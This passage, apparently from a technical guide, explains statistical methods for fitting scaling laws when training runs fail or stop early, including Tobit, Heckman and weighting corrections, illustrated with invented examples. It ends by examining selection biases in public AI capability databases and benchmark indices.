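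Even a 4% error, the best they typically obtained, is large for fitting a scaling law. On a loss of 2.17 it is 0.09, a quarter of the reducible loss. That may be accurate enough to tell a poor recipe from a good one, but a point that uncertain should have little influence on the fit.

Past runs can supply both the late drop and an interval. Lin, Ament and colleagues (2026), in *Empirical Gaussian Processes*, estimate the average curve from earlier runs, along with how strongly the values at different points vary together. They then update the prediction for a new run using the part already recorded. With one early measurement and one final loss, and ignoring measurement noise, the calculation is

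predicted final loss = m_F + r (s_F/s_E)(x − m_E)

standard deviation = s_F √(1 − r²)

- x is the new run's loss at the early point.
- m_E and s_E are the mean and standard deviation of past runs' losses at that point.
- m_F and s_F are the same for their final losses.
- r is the correlation between early and final losses.

Suppose past runs of the same recipe had an average loss of 2.35 at 60% of training, with a standard deviation of 0.04, and 2.18 at the end, with a standard deviation of 0.03. If the correlation r between the two losses is 0.9, run 5's loss of 2.34 at 60% predicts a final loss of 2.17, with a standard deviation of 0.013 and a 95% interval of 2.15 to 2.20.

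The full method can learn from incomplete curves, so stopped runs can help predict other stopped runs. Its intervals also widen again where there are few past curves. On LCBench, a benchmark of learning curves, it consistently beat a transformer-based predictor, but Lin and colleagues did not test it on the pretraining of large language models. A more basic problem is that a laboratory rarely has dozens of earlier runs at the largest scale.

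### Matching a curve shared by a model family

Bergsma and colleagues get around this by using small models as the reference. They divide the loss at each point by the run's final loss and plot the result against the fraction of training completed. Curves from models of very different sizes then fall almost on top of one another, which they call collapse, provided that three settings match:

- the shape of the learning-rate schedule
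- the number of tokens per parameter
- the optimiser's timescale, τ = B/(ηλD), where B is the batch size in tokens, η the learning rate, λ the weight decay (a steady pull of the parameters towards zero) and D the number of training tokens

The timescale is roughly the share of training over which the optimiser averages its adjustments.

To predict a large run's final loss, the analyst trains a small model with the same three settings and divides its loss curve by its final loss. The analyst then divides the large run's partial curve by candidate final losses and chooses the one that brings it closest to the small model's scaled curve. If the scaled curve is at 1.075 after 60% of training and run 5's loss at that point is 2.34, run 5's estimated final loss is 2.34/1.075, or 2.18.

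A laboratory without a matching small run can use a formula for the shared curve. Bergsma and colleagues fitted one to 112 curves from 111-million-parameter models and tested it on 170 curves from larger ones. The average error was 1.37% on the small models used for the fit, 1.07% at 610 million parameters, and 0.54% at 3.3 billion, although only seven curves came from the largest size. These figures measure error in the shape of the curve over the last 80% of training, not in the predicted final loss.

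In three of four sets of tuning runs, the predictions of final loss had much smaller average errors than simply using the current loss. In the fourth, very large batches made the curves noisy, and the prediction for one setting had a large error.

A 1% error in extrapolating run 5's final loss would be about 0.02, or 6% of its reducible loss. Changing the seed moved the loss by only about 0.008 in the small-model tests, so an extrapolated result needs a wider interval than a measured one.

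The method has mainly been tested with one optimiser, AdamW, and on training that passes through the data once. A change of data mixture late in training could break it. It also works better with losses on held-out text than with training losses. In some of the larger models, the training loss fell below the shared curve near the end, while the loss on held-out text kept following it.

### When finished runs mislead the predictor

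All these predictors learn from finished runs, which may differ from stopped ones. Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026) faced this problem in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*. They trained 23,788 small image models for up to 15 epochs (passes through the data) and predicted each model's final accuracy from its settings and first five epochs. On settings not used in development, the predictions explained 92% to 99% of the variance in final accuracy.

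That score applies only to runs with a final accuracy. Diverged runs have none, so the researchers left them out of the accuracy test and predicted failure as a separate outcome. The accuracy predictor alone could predict a respectable final accuracy for a run that was about to diverge.

Tuning rules raise a related problem because they determine which runs finish. Two common methods, successive halving and Hyperband, repeatedly drop the worst runs in a group. Google's Vizier service can stop a run that falls behind the median of earlier runs at the same point in training. These are informative stops when the analyst knows only each run's size and amount of data.

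An analyst who also has the losses that the rule used is in a better position. The condition for safely ignoring the stop becomes

P(stop | early curve, recipe, final loss) = P(stop | early curve, recipe)

If runs with the same early curve and recipe are equally likely to be stopped whatever final loss they would reach, then by Bayes' rule the stopped runs would have had the same distribution of final losses as the finished ones. A tuning rule that depends only on recorded losses meets this condition, because the final loss does not exist yet when the rule is applied. The condition may fail if a manager also acts on an unrecorded test score.

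Suppose early and final losses have a correlation of 0.8 and someone stops half the runs. The analyst uses the finished runs to learn how early losses predict final ones, then fills in the missing final losses. The table shows how far the estimated average final loss falls below the true average, where σ is the spread of final losses.

| Basis for stopping half the runs | Finished runs only | With missing results filled in |
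|---|---|---|
| Recorded early losses | 0.64σ | 0 |
| Accurate information about the final loss that is not in the curve | 0.48σ | 0.48σ |

The second row is an extreme case, since no manager knows the future that well. But it shows that filling in results from the curve cannot correct the bias when the decision to stop a run was based on information that isn't in the curve. This is why the register's entry on what the person deciding knew matters so much.

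If a tuning rule stops every run above a certain early loss, no runs with such a start finish, and the analyst has to assume that early loss predicts final loss in the same way for them as for the other runs. A laboratory can check this assumption by randomly choosing one in ten of the runs the rule would stop and letting them continue. The analyst then counts each of those results ten times when estimating the average for all the runs.

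The condition should include the recipe because the loss curves of runs with different settings can cross. When Bergsma and colleagues varied the batch size and kept the weight decay fixed, the ranking of the runs by loss halfway through training was a poor predictor of their final ranking. When they adjusted the weight decay to keep τ constant, the ranking stayed the same, and they could reliably pick the best batch size after 25% of training.

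In another comparison, they varied the weight decay and chose the run with the lowest predicted final loss. For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the choice made after 30% of training was nearly as good as the true best, as was the choice made after 10% for a 3.3-billion-parameter model. Choosing the run with the lowest current loss worked early in training for the larger model but failed for the smaller one. A rule that compares only current losses can therefore stop the run that would have finished best.

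### Failures after the last measurement

Extrapolating from a stopped run's loss curve cannot account for a fault that starts later and leaves no trace in the recorded part. Bergsma and colleagues found such a fault in a 1.8-billion-parameter run. The raw training loss did not visibly rise until after 90% of training, but comparison with a smaller model's curve showed that the problem had begun near 60%, when the job restarted with a different hardware allocation. The cause was a numerical error in the loss computation that appeared only at certain per-device batch sizes. After they fixed the code and restarted from before the fault, the run followed the shared curve closely.

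A forecast made at 50% of training would have been about right for the repaired run but wrong for the original. If the original had stopped at 80%, its raw loss would still have looked normal, and only the comparison would have revealed the fault. Some recipes in the reinforcement-learning study also broke down when trained for slightly longer than the screening test.

An extrapolated result is therefore an estimate of the loss if nothing goes wrong. If one in ten runs of this size fails in the last 40% of training, run 5's 95% interval has only about an 86% chance of containing the result. A forecast has to allow for such failures if it covers all launched runs rather than only completed ones.

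Other measurements may give some warning. Naik and colleagues found that adding gradient noise and parameter growth to the usual curves improved their predictions in every setting, though sometimes negligibly. They deliberately included many runs close to failure, so their error rates do not apply to ordinary training. They recommend using such predictions to support decisions about compute, not to stop runs automatically.

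### Choosing what to do with a stopped run

An analyst can work through four options in order:

1. Record the run as a failure if its loss diverged, or if it left the shared curve and did not return. Extrapolating from the healthy part would credit the recipe with a result it never reached.
2. Decay the learning rate and use the result if the curve is healthy, the checkpoint survives and the laboratory is willing to train further.
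3. Extrapolate with an interval if the run got through about a third of its planned training, or somewhat less if a matching reference curve exists. The reason for the stop should also depend only on recorded information.
4. Keep only a bound in all other cases. For a healthy run, the last loss is an upper limit on what a run designed to end at that point would reach. The bound can enter the fit through a likelihood term.

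For the six unfinished runs in the invented example, this gives:

| Run | What happened | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Diverged | Record as a failure |
| 5 | Hardware crash at 60% | Decay and use, as a run with 105 billion tokens |
| 6 | Stopped for safety at 80% | Extrapolate the loss without further training, but not the test scores that led to the stop |
| 7 | Abandoned at 50%, after a comparison with recorded losses of two rivals | Decay and use if the checkpoint still exists; otherwise extrapolate |
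| 9 | Stopped by a tuning rule at 25% | Extrapolate if there is a matching reference curve; otherwise keep the bound of 2.68 |
| 10 | Out of budget at 70% | Decay over 5 billion tokens if the laboratory can find 4% of the planned compute; otherwise extrapolate |

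## Fitting a scaling law that includes failed and stopped runs

A laboratory with a full register and some repaired partial runs still has to fit a curve to a mixture of finished results, failures and bounds, and one formula can't handle all of them.

### Separating completion from results

A two-part model fits two curves. The first gives the chance p that a run launched with compute C completes. The second gives the result if it does, using the trend line for y, the logarithm of reducible loss:

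ln[p/(1 − p)] = g₀ − g₁ log₁₀ C

y = a − b ln C + ε, for completed runs

The constant g₀ sets the level of the first curve, and g₁ sets how quickly the odds of completion fall with each tenfold increase in compute. The analyst fits the first curve to every run in the denominator and the second only to completed runs. Together they give the chance that a new launch ends with a loss of x or better:

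P(completes with loss ≤ x) = p × Φ((ln(x − E) − μ)/σ)

Here μ is the value of y that the second curve predicts. For 7 billion parameters and 140 billion tokens, the refitted law predicts a loss of 2.17. If 70% of such launches complete and σ is 0.05, the chance that a launch completes with a loss of 2.20 or lower is 0.70 × 0.93, or 65%.

*ScAn-Bench* (2026) applies this split to real runs. It offers fast predictors of training results, built from over 1,000 runs for each of two model families, so that researchers can test scaling methods with little compute. For the family that learns to match images with text, one predictor estimates the loss and a separate one estimates whether a configuration will diverge.

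The two parts can be wrong about the same runs. The failure predictor that Naik and colleagues built for small image models missed 19 of 289 failures that began after the five epochs it used as input. Most of these runs had looked healthy early, and many of the largest errors in predicted accuracy came from similar runs. A forecaster who treats the two errors as independent will therefore be overconfident.

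The completion curve is also least certain at the largest scale. In the invented flow count, 26 of 31 runs completed at the smallest size but only one of six at the largest. The true completion rate at the largest size could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4% to 64%. Fitting one curve to all sizes narrows this range by using data from smaller runs, but that only helps if large runs fail for the same reasons. If no run completed at some scale, the results curve there is an untested extrapolation.

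### Why a diverged run should not get an invented loss

Entering a very high loss for each diverged run makes it possible to fit a single curve, but the invented value raises the typical reducible loss. Suppose one run in ten diverges at the 7-billion-parameter size and the other nine average 2.17. The table shows the size of the increase, calculated from the average of y.

| Loss entered for the diverged run | Rise in typical reducible loss |
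|---|---|
| 3.0 | 13% |
| 6.9, the last loss of run 4 in the ten-launch example | 30% |
| 10.4, the loss of an untrained model | 37% |

An analyst could defend any of these values, and no measurement can settle the choice. The nine healthy runs are the same in every row, yet the fitted curve moves as if their results were worse. In the two-part model, the tenth run lowers the completion rate to 90% and does not change the results curve.

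Wortsman and colleagues cap a diverged run's loss at the initial loss to measure sensitivity to the learning rate, not to estimate what the run would have achieved. Hu and colleagues warn that filling in test scores for failed runs "fabricates observations". A laboratory that knows the cost of a failure can multiply it by 1 − p after fitting the curves.

Robust fitting with the Huber loss doesn't fully solve the problem. Besiroglu and colleagues used that method and reported the log-likelihood, a measure of how probable the data are under the fitted curve. Adding the five high-loss runs lowered it from 880 to 758, or by about 24 per added run, whereas the other 240 runs had contributed an average of about 3.7 each. Those five losses were real measurements, but an invented loss could distort the fit just as much.

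### Runs whose result is worse than a known threshold

Some missing runs did have a result, but the register shows only that it was worse than some value c. This happens, for example, if a script deletes final losses above a cutoff but logs each deletion. James Tobin introduced a method for such data in Econometrica (1958) to study household spending on durable goods, which cannot fall below zero. Another economist later named the method Tobit, according to *Tobit Models* (Amemiya, 1982).

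A completed run contributes the height of the normal curve at its observed result:

(1/σ) φ((y − μ)/σ)

For a censored run, the analyst adds up the curve over every value above c. The total is the probability of a result worse than c:

1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)

If the runs are independent, the likelihood of the whole data set is the product of these terms. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum:

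ln L = Σ over completed runs [ln φ((y − μ)/σ) − ln σ] + Σ over censored runs ln[1 − Φ((c − μ)/σ)]

For each run, μ = a − b ln C, and a computer searches for the a, b and σ that maximize ln L. If the analyst knows instead that a result was better than c, the term is Φ((c − μ)/σ).

A loose bound adds almost no information to the fit. For run 9 in the ten-launch example, the only bound is its last loss of 2.68, after 35 billion tokens. The law predicts 2.29 for a run designed to end there. With σ at 0.05, the bound is twelve standard deviations above the prediction, so the term is practically 1 whatever the constants are.

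#### Repairing the biased example

In the earlier example of a forecast that was too optimistic, the true trend at the upper scale was −0.345 and the laboratory had dropped every run above it. The remaining half averaged −0.385. Suppose the register records the other half as "worse than −0.345". The likelihood is highest where its slope with respect to μ is zero, which gives

Σ over completed runs (y − μ)/σ + Σ over censored runs φ(z)/[1 − Φ(z)] = 0, with z = (c − μ)/σ

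For runs above c, the ratio in the second sum is their average distance above the trend, in units of σ. The table covers three values of μ, with equal numbers of completed and censored runs.

| Trial value of μ | Contribution per completed run | Contribution per censored run | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.385 | 0 | +1.366 | +1.37 |
| −0.345 | −0.798 | +0.798 | 0 |
| −0.305 | −1.596 | +0.368 | −1.23 |

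The contributions cancel at the true value, −0.345. The slope returns to 0.05, and the forecast of reducible loss at 100,000 times the smallest compute rises from 0.526 to the correct 0.562. Entering the threshold as the result of each censored run would have given −0.365, removing only half the bias.

#### Why the count matters

The second sum has one term for each censored run, so the repair works only if the analyst knows how many there were. Suppose five runs completed at the upper scale with the same average as before, and σ is known to be 0.05. The estimate then depends on the number of censored runs in the register:

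| Censored runs counted | Estimated trend at the upper scale | Forecast of reducible loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.385 | 0.526 |
| 2 | −0.364 | 0.545 |
| 5 (the true number) | −0.345 | 0.562 |
| 10 | −0.327 | 0.580 |

If the count is lost but the cutoff is known, the analyst can use a truncated likelihood, which Amemiya also gives. It divides the density of each completed run by Φ((c − μ)/σ), the chance that a run survives the cutoff. The correction then relies entirely on the shape of the distribution below the cutoff, and it is much less precise. With σ known, the standard error of the estimated trend is:

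- 0.32σ with all ten results
- 0.35σ with five results and a count of the other five
- 0.74σ with five results and only the cutoff

Losing the five exact results therefore does little harm to the estimate, as long as the laboratory records how many runs are missing them. An average of only the completed runs has the smallest standard error, 0.27σ, but it is biased.

#### Limits of the Tobit model

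The threshold must also be known. Amemiya notes that the model generally cannot be estimated if the threshold varies between cases and nobody recorded it. That rules out most runs that a manager abandoned by private judgement. A tuning rule that stops runs with a high early loss doesn't supply a threshold either, because it sets no lower limit on the final loss those runs would have reached.

The model also assumes that censored runs come from the same distribution as completed ones, which isn't true of diverged runs. Entering run 4 as "worse than 6.90" puts it 53 standard deviations above the trend, and that one run would lower the log-likelihood by about 1,400. The search would reduce this penalty by distorting the whole curve, much as it would with an invented loss.

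Using 1 − Φ for censored runs also assumes that the scatter is normally distributed, but scaling studies usually fit with the Huber loss. Besiroglu and colleagues constructed a probability distribution whose negative log-likelihood equals the Huber loss. An analyst could add censored runs to the usual fit by replacing 1 − Φ with the upper-tail area of this distribution.

An uncorrected cutoff can change the slope of the fitted curve as well as its height. If a script deletes every final loss above one fixed value, it deletes mostly small models, which flattens the slope. Amemiya reports a proof that when the predictors are normally distributed, a fixed cutoff shrinks all the slopes by the same proportion. He also gives a counterexample with predictors that are not normal, in which two true slopes of 1 came out as 1.11 and 0.89. A scaling law with separate terms for parameters and data could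 be distorted in a similar way, which would make its recommended split between the two wrong.

*Neural Model-based Optimization with Right-Censored Observations* (2020) uses the same Tobit likelihood to train neural networks. It compares this approach with ignoring the censoring and with an older method that fills in the missing values before the final fit. In its illustration, the Tobit version gave predictions close to the true values, while filling in values first could make predictions inaccurate. The illustration used a different kind of problem, so a laboratory should still test the method on its own simulated runs.

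### Weighting by the chance of completion

If the register contains the information that decided which runs stopped, the analyst can let each completed run also stand in for similar runs that did not finish. Each completed run gets a weight of one divided by its chance of completion, and the analyst chooses a and b to minimise

Σ over completed runs (1/pᵢ)(yᵢ − a + b ln Cᵢ)²

Take an invented set of 20 launches at one scale. Ten had an early loss spike and ten did not.

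| Early curve | Launched | Completed | Average y of completed runs | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No spike | 10 | 9 | −0.38 | 1.11 |
| Spike | 10 | 3 | −0.28 | 3.33 |

The unweighted average of the completed runs is −0.355. Weighting makes each group count as ten runs and changes the average to −0.33. Uneven weights reduce precision, so the 12 completed runs give about as much information as nine equally weighted ones.

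The weights must depend on whatever caused the stops. In the Tobit example, half the runs at the upper scale were missing, so weights based on compute alone would be 2 for every surviving run, and the average would stay at −0.385. Weighting therefore requires the same condition as filling in results from early curves, which is that the decision to stop did not depend on anything unrecorded about the result.

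Weighting also requires some completed runs in every group. If none of the ten runs with a spike had finished, no result could represent them, and the same is true of a scale at which no run completed. A smooth completion curve might still give runs at that scale a 2% chance of finishing, which implies a weight of 50, but there would be no result to apply the weight to.

Jonkers, Van Wallendael and colleagues (2026), in *Proper Scoring Rules for Right-Censored Survival Data*, prove a similar limit for forecasts of when an event will happen. Their scoring method recovers the true distribution only up to times that observation could reach, and it assumes that, given the recorded features, when observation ends is unrelated to when the event happens. In their experiments, scores based on a fixed model of when observation ends ranked the true forecast first, but scores that recalculated their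 weights from each forecast could reverse the ranking. An analyst comparing scaling laws should therefore estimate the runs' chances of completion once, from the register, and use those estimates for every candidate law.

Gaps can also arise before launch, through the choice of which runs to try, and weighting can't supply results for settings that nobody tried. *ScAn-Bench* compares four ways of choosing runs and predicts results at 20 times the largest compute in the data. Of the four, a search method called CARBS, which concentrates on promising settings, traced the best achievable losses most closely within the range of the data. However, it led to poor predictions of the best model size because it had explored so little of that range.

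### Modelling the decision to stop

Unrecorded reasons for stopping call for a different approach. Heckman (1979), in *Sample Selection Bias As a Specification Error*, treats the bias as the effect of a variable missing from the regression, and shows how to estimate that variable. His application was women's labour supply. For training runs, the model has one equation for completion and one for the result:

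the run completes if wγ + u > 0

y = a − b ln C + ε

- w contains the recorded influences on completion, and γ their effects.
- u covers everything else that affects completion. It has a standard normal distribution.
- ρ is the correlation between u and ε. It is negative if runs with better results are more likely to finish.

The average result of completed runs is then

mean(y | C, w, completed) = a − b ln C + ρσ · φ(wγ)/Φ(wγ)

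The last term is the missing variable. When half the runs complete, the ratio is 0.798. If ρ is −1, so that results alone decide which runs finish, the model gives the same bias as the earlier example. If ρ is −0.5, the bias is half as large. If ρ is 0, selection doesn't bias the completed-only fit.

The original method has these steps:

1. Estimate γ from all launches, completed or not.
2. Calculate φ(wγ)/Φ(wγ) for each completed run.
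3. Add that ratio to the regression as an extra predictor. Its coefficient estimates ρσ.
4. Adjust the standard errors, because the ratio is itself an estimate.

Fitting both equations together by maximum likelihood is now the preferred method, according to the tutorial *The Heckman Sample Selection Model*. In its simulated example, 1,825 of the 5,000 cases have no result, the true slope is 0.5, and the true correlation is 0.8. The joint fit estimates a slope of 0.49 and a correlation of 0.79, while the step-by-step method estimates 0.49 and 0.77.

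Scaling studies rarely have data that suit the method as well as the simulation's data, which have thousands of cases, normally distributed errors, and a variable that affects which results are visible but does not directly affect the results. For training runs, that variable might be the fault rate of the machines a scheduler assigned to a run, provided the assignment did not depend on how promising the run was.

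Without a variable that affects completion but not loss, Heckman's model can't easily separate selection from the effect of compute on loss. If 90%, 75% and 50% of runs complete at three evenly spaced scales, the inverse Mills ratio is 0.20, 0.42 and 0.80. A straight line comes within 0.05 of all three values, so the fitted slope of the scaling law can absorb nearly all of the selection effect. With a few dozen runs, the estimate of ρ, the correlation between the errors in the completion and loss equations, would be almost useless. The model also can't correct for selection at a scale where no runs completed, and it doesn't apply to runs that diverged, because it assumes that every missing run has a result that someone could in principle have observed.

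### Competing causes of stopping

A single completion rate mixes causes that may not recur together. A new project might have a larger budget but the same unstable recipe. If the register gives the end code and progress of every run, the analyst can estimate each cause separately:

h(k, t) = runs ended by cause k in stage t / runs still going at the start of stage t

share of launches ended by cause k = Σ over stages S(t) × h(k, t)

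S(t) is the share of launches still going at the start of stage t. In an invented example, a laboratory launches 100 runs of the same size:

| Stage | Still going at the start | Diverged | Stopped by a tuning rule at the end of the stage | Out of budget at the end of the stage | Completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First half | 100 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| Second half | 60 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 54 |

Under current practice, 16% of launches diverge. In each half of training, 10% of the runs still going diverge. If none of 100 runs had been stopped early, 10 would have diverged in the first half and 9 of the remaining 90 in the second, for a total of 19%. The 16% rate is useful for forecasting how launches will end if runs are managed the same way, and the 19% rate is useful for judging the recipe.

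The second figure assumes that the 30 runs stopped at the halfway point were no more likely to diverge than the 60 that went on. A tuning rule can easily break this assumption by selectively stopping unstable runs. If all 20 runs it stopped were heading for divergence, the figure would be 37%. Faulty end codes are also a problem. Hu and colleagues recorded five unexplained stops, and no formula could divide them between divergence and arithmetic limits.

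### Worst-case bounds when the cause is unknown

Sometimes the register shows only that runs are missing. If the score has fixed limits, the analyst can assume first that every missing run would have got the lowest score and then that every one would have got the highest. With a share p of runs finishing, an average score m among them, and limits L and U, the average over all runs lies between

p × m + (1 − p) × L and p × m + (1 − p) × U

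If 75% of runs finish with a mean score of 0.60 on a scale from 0 to 1, the mean over all runs lies between 0.45 and 0.70. These bounds don't require any assumption about why runs stopped. Adding more runs doesn't narrow them if the same share is missing.

Extrapolation widens the uncertainty from missing runs. Suppose all runs finish at a small scale, with a mean accuracy of 0.40, and 75% finish at 1,000 times the compute, with a mean of 0.60. Extending a straight line by another factor of 100 in compute gives 0.73 from the completed runs alone, but 0.48 to 0.90 if the missing runs could have had any accuracy from 0 to 1. Accuracy doesn't rise in a straight line, so this example only illustrates how fast the range grows.

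Hu and colleagues tried bounds of this kind, which they credit to the economist Charles Manski. Three of their four methods had no finished run, so the average score of each of those three could be anything from 0 to 1. The bounds could not show which method scored higher in any of the six pairs.

Extra knowledge can narrow the range. If the laboratory is confident that the missing runs were no better on average than the finished ones, the upper bound in the first example falls from 0.70 to 0.60. If the benchmark has four answer choices per question and the missing models would have scored at least as well as guessing on average, the lower bound rises from 0.45 to 0.51.

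For loss, there is no upper bound, because loss has no maximum. The bounds cover the unknown score that a run interrupted by a power failure would have reached if it had continued. Diverged runs raise a more basic problem. If a run's parameters overflowed, there is no working model to score, so an average that includes the run is undefined until somebody decides what score to give a failed run.

It is better to report the diverged runs separately. If the missing 25% of launches consists of 10% that diverged and 15% that stopped for unknown reasons, the mean score for the 90% that did not diverge lies between 0.50 and 0.67, assuming the unexplained stops would all have finished. A yes-or-no question, such as whether a launch produced a model that scored at least 0.50, can include the diverged runs by counting them as "no". If 60% of launches produced such a model, the share that would have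 done so without the unexplained stops lies between 60% and 75%.

These ranges leave out uncertainty about the curve. Mlodozeniec and Frei developed an algorithm that finds the range of predictions among all fits whose fitting loss is within 1% of the best. An analyst could run it under both extreme assumptions about the missing runs and report the lowest and highest predictions.

### How bad must the missing runs be?

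Worst-case bounds are often too wide to support any conclusion. A tipping-point analysis instead calculates how bad the missing runs would have to be to reverse a given conclusion, so that the reader can judge whether that is plausible.

In the example with a mean score of 0.60, suppose we conclude that launched runs average at least 0.50. The missing quarter of the runs would have to average below 0.20 to overturn this. That is worse than guessing on a four-choice test, so the conclusion is fairly safe for runs that stopped without diverging.

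The biased loss forecast is much more fragile. Suppose the laboratory will pay for the large run only if its predicted reducible loss is 0.55 or lower. The completed-only forecast of 0.526 passes. Let δ be the difference in average y between the missing and the completed runs at the upper scale, with a positive δ meaning that the missing runs are worse. With half the runs missing, the corrected average there is

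−0.385 + 0.5δ

The forecast reaches 0.55 when this average is −0.359, so the tipping point is a δ of about 0.053. The decision reverses if the missing runs have about 5% more reducible loss than the completed ones, a difference of roughly one standard deviation. In the example, the true difference is 0.080, so the laboratory would be wrong to go ahead.

Different causes can have different values of δ. If two of five missing runs were hardware crashes, the analyst might set δ to zero for those two, and the decision would then reverse at a δ of about 0.09 for the other three. An analyst who can't estimate Heckman's ρ can vary it in the same way. Here the decision reverses at a ρ of about −0.7.

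Analysts should base the plausible range for δ on evidence, such as the gap between the early curves of stopped and finished runs, or the results of continuing a random sample of stopped runs. They should set the range before calculating the tipping point, because afterwards they may be tempted to dismiss as unrealistic any value that would reverse the conclusion.

### Choosing a method

One register will often need several of these methods, because each end code calls for its own treatment.

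| What the analyst has | Method | Key assumption | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| All launches, with diverged runs marked | Two-part model | Completion follows the same curve at the target scale | Some failures appear only at larger scale, or no run completed there |
| A count of runs with results worse than a recorded threshold | Tobit likelihood | Censored and completed runs share one distribution of known shape | Nobody recorded the threshold, or the runs diverged |
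| A known cutoff but no count | Truncated likelihood | The shape of the distribution is exactly right | Few runs, or an unknown cutoff |
| Everything that influenced the decision to stop | Weighting by the inverse chance of completion | Nothing unrecorded about the result affected the decision | No run completed in some group or at some scale |
| A variable that affects completion but not the result | Heckman's model | The errors in both equations are normal | Only compute predicts completion, or the runs diverged |
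| The end code and progress of every run | Competing causes | To remove a cause, the runs it stopped must resemble those that continued | A tuning rule picks out unstable runs, or the codes mix causes |
| A count of missing runs and a score with fixed limits | Worst-case bounds | Every missing run would have had a score | The measure is loss, or the runs diverged |
| A count of missing runs and a conclusion to test | Tipping-point analysis | Evidence limits how bad the missing runs could be | Nothing is known about the missing runs |
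| No count, cutoff or causes | No correction; describe the fit as covering completed and kept runs only | None for that limited description | The forecast is about launched runs |

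## Judging forecasts built on released models

Most public forecasts of AI capabilities are made without a run register. Forecasters start with models that companies have released and testers have scored, and they usually narrow these down further before drawing a trend line. They rarely know how many runs failed, but their rules for choosing among released models are public, so readers can check them.

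### How a model gets into a database

Epoch AI, a research organisation, keeps a public database of more than 3,500 machine-learning models. Its staff find them through papers, news and an automated weekly search, and they describe the list as non-exhaustive. Forecasters can select from it by label:

| Label | Rule | What the rule depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Notable | Advanced the state of the art, drew over 1,000 citations, had over a million monthly users, mattered historically, or cost over $1 million | Mostly success |
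| Frontier | Among the ten models with the most training compute at its release | Compute |
| Large-scale | Trained with more than 10^23 FLOPs | Compute |

A company chooses the compute before it knows the result, so a disappointing model still counts as frontier if it was large enough. The notable label applies mostly to successful models, although its cost rule also includes expensive models that disappointed. No label can cover a model that is unknown outside the company.

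Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, faced this selection when forecasting how many released models will exceed the compute thresholds used in regulation. They fitted their forecast to 296 notable models from 2017 to 2023 and left out 2024, whose entries were more likely to be incomplete. Their median estimate is 165 models above 10^25 FLOPs by the end of 2028, with a 90% interval of 103 to 306. They warn that the notability rules make the median closer to a lower bound, especially for models far smaller than the largest, and that the size of this error is hard to estimate.

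The problem gets worse over time if the threshold is fixed. In 2023, 10^25 FLOPs was a fifth of the compute used by the largest model in their data. In their median case, compute for AI grows 4.1-fold a year, or more than a thousandfold in five years. A model just above the threshold in 2028 would therefore be far below the frontier, where the database is missing the most models. Their forecast of 14 to 16 models a year within a factor of ten of the largest run should be less affected.

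The rules also change. According to its *Changelog*, Epoch AI clarified the frontier rule in May 2025 and widened the scope of the documentation that July. Anyone who reuses the data should record the date they downloaded it.

### How the capabilities index selects models

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives this formula for a model's expected score on a benchmark:

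expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

- C is the model's capability, which is its ECI.
- D is the benchmark's difficulty. A model with C equal to D should score 50%.
- α sets how quickly scores rise as capability passes the difficulty level.

The scale has no natural units, so Epoch AI fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

In September 2026, the index covered 264 models and 59 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Included benchmarks*. The index excluded models with fewer than four scores and models from before 2023. According to Epoch AI's *Publications*, it switched on 4 November 2026 to a Bayesian model, which gives better-justified uncertainty estimates. Under the current, stricter entry rule, a model needs at least four scores between 0.1 and 0.9, after an adjustment that sets random guessing to zero. Once a model qualifies, all its scores count.

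A new model that scores above 0.9 on six benchmarks and between 0.1 and 0.9 on three would have qualified in September but doesn't now. The reason for the rule is sound, since a score near the top or bottom of a test is a poor measure of how capable the model is. But the rule makes inclusion depend on results, so a very strong model may have to wait for harder tests, and a model that fails nearly everything may never be included.

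The new intervals describe how uncertain a model's position is, given its scores, but they don't account for missing models. Epoch AI uses only benchmark scores and makes no assumption about release date, organisation or compute, so the fit can't correct for companies that release only their better models.

The tests also cover smaller models less completely than frontier models. In a discussion of Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, staff explain that they prioritize frontier models. The gap has little effect on a trend fitted to the best models, but it could easily distort a curve fitted across all sizes.

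### Private tests and published scores

Developers can also choose which scores to publish. Epoch AI acknowledges in its *FAQ* that they might publish only flattering results, and that relying on those alone could bias the index. It therefore runs its own tests and collects scores from independent leaderboards, which report both good and bad results.

An independent leaderboard gives less protection against selective reporting if it lets developers test several private variants and publish only the best one. If ten variants are equally good and chance in the voting gives each score a standard deviation of 10 points, the highest score will be about 15 points too high on average. The same bias arises when only the best of ten training runs is reported. New votes after release will gradually remove the excess, unless the leaderboard keeps counting the old votes at full weight.

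Usually the variants will differ in quality too. The share of the winner's lead that is real is

real share = s² / (s² + e²)

where s is the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the measurement error. If both are 10 points, the winner's score will be about 22 points above the average variant, and half of that lead will last. The lasting half causes no error in a forecast of released models, because the developer really does release a better model. The other half is luck. If the developer publishes the winner's score but ships a different variant, customers may get none of the 22 points.

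Epoch AI did something similar on a small scale in September 2026, when it used each model's highest benchmark score across settings such as thinking effort for the index. Much of the resulting gain is real, because more thinking often improves answers. But a model with five settings has more chances at a lucky score than a model with one, so if newer models have more settings, the trend will be slightly too steep.

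### Trend lines made of record-setters

After these steps, forecasters often discard most of the remaining models. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) used only models that were state of the art at release to extrapolate three years ahead in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, the paper behind the ECI. They call this forecast naive and note that it ignores what drives the trend.

Epoch AI used the same kind of selection on data from 1 September 2026. It fitted one line to 10 record-setting models without built-in reasoning and another to 13 reasoning models, which work through a problem before they answer. The first line rises by 6 points a year and the second by 14. The table lists 110 models released after GPT-4.5, but only 11 of them were used to fit the reasoning line.

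METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, tracks a different measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) draws its trend using only models whose horizon beat every earlier one. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* states that the organisation measures public models, sometimes long after release, and may skip some because of limited capacity. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also evaluate public models in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026).

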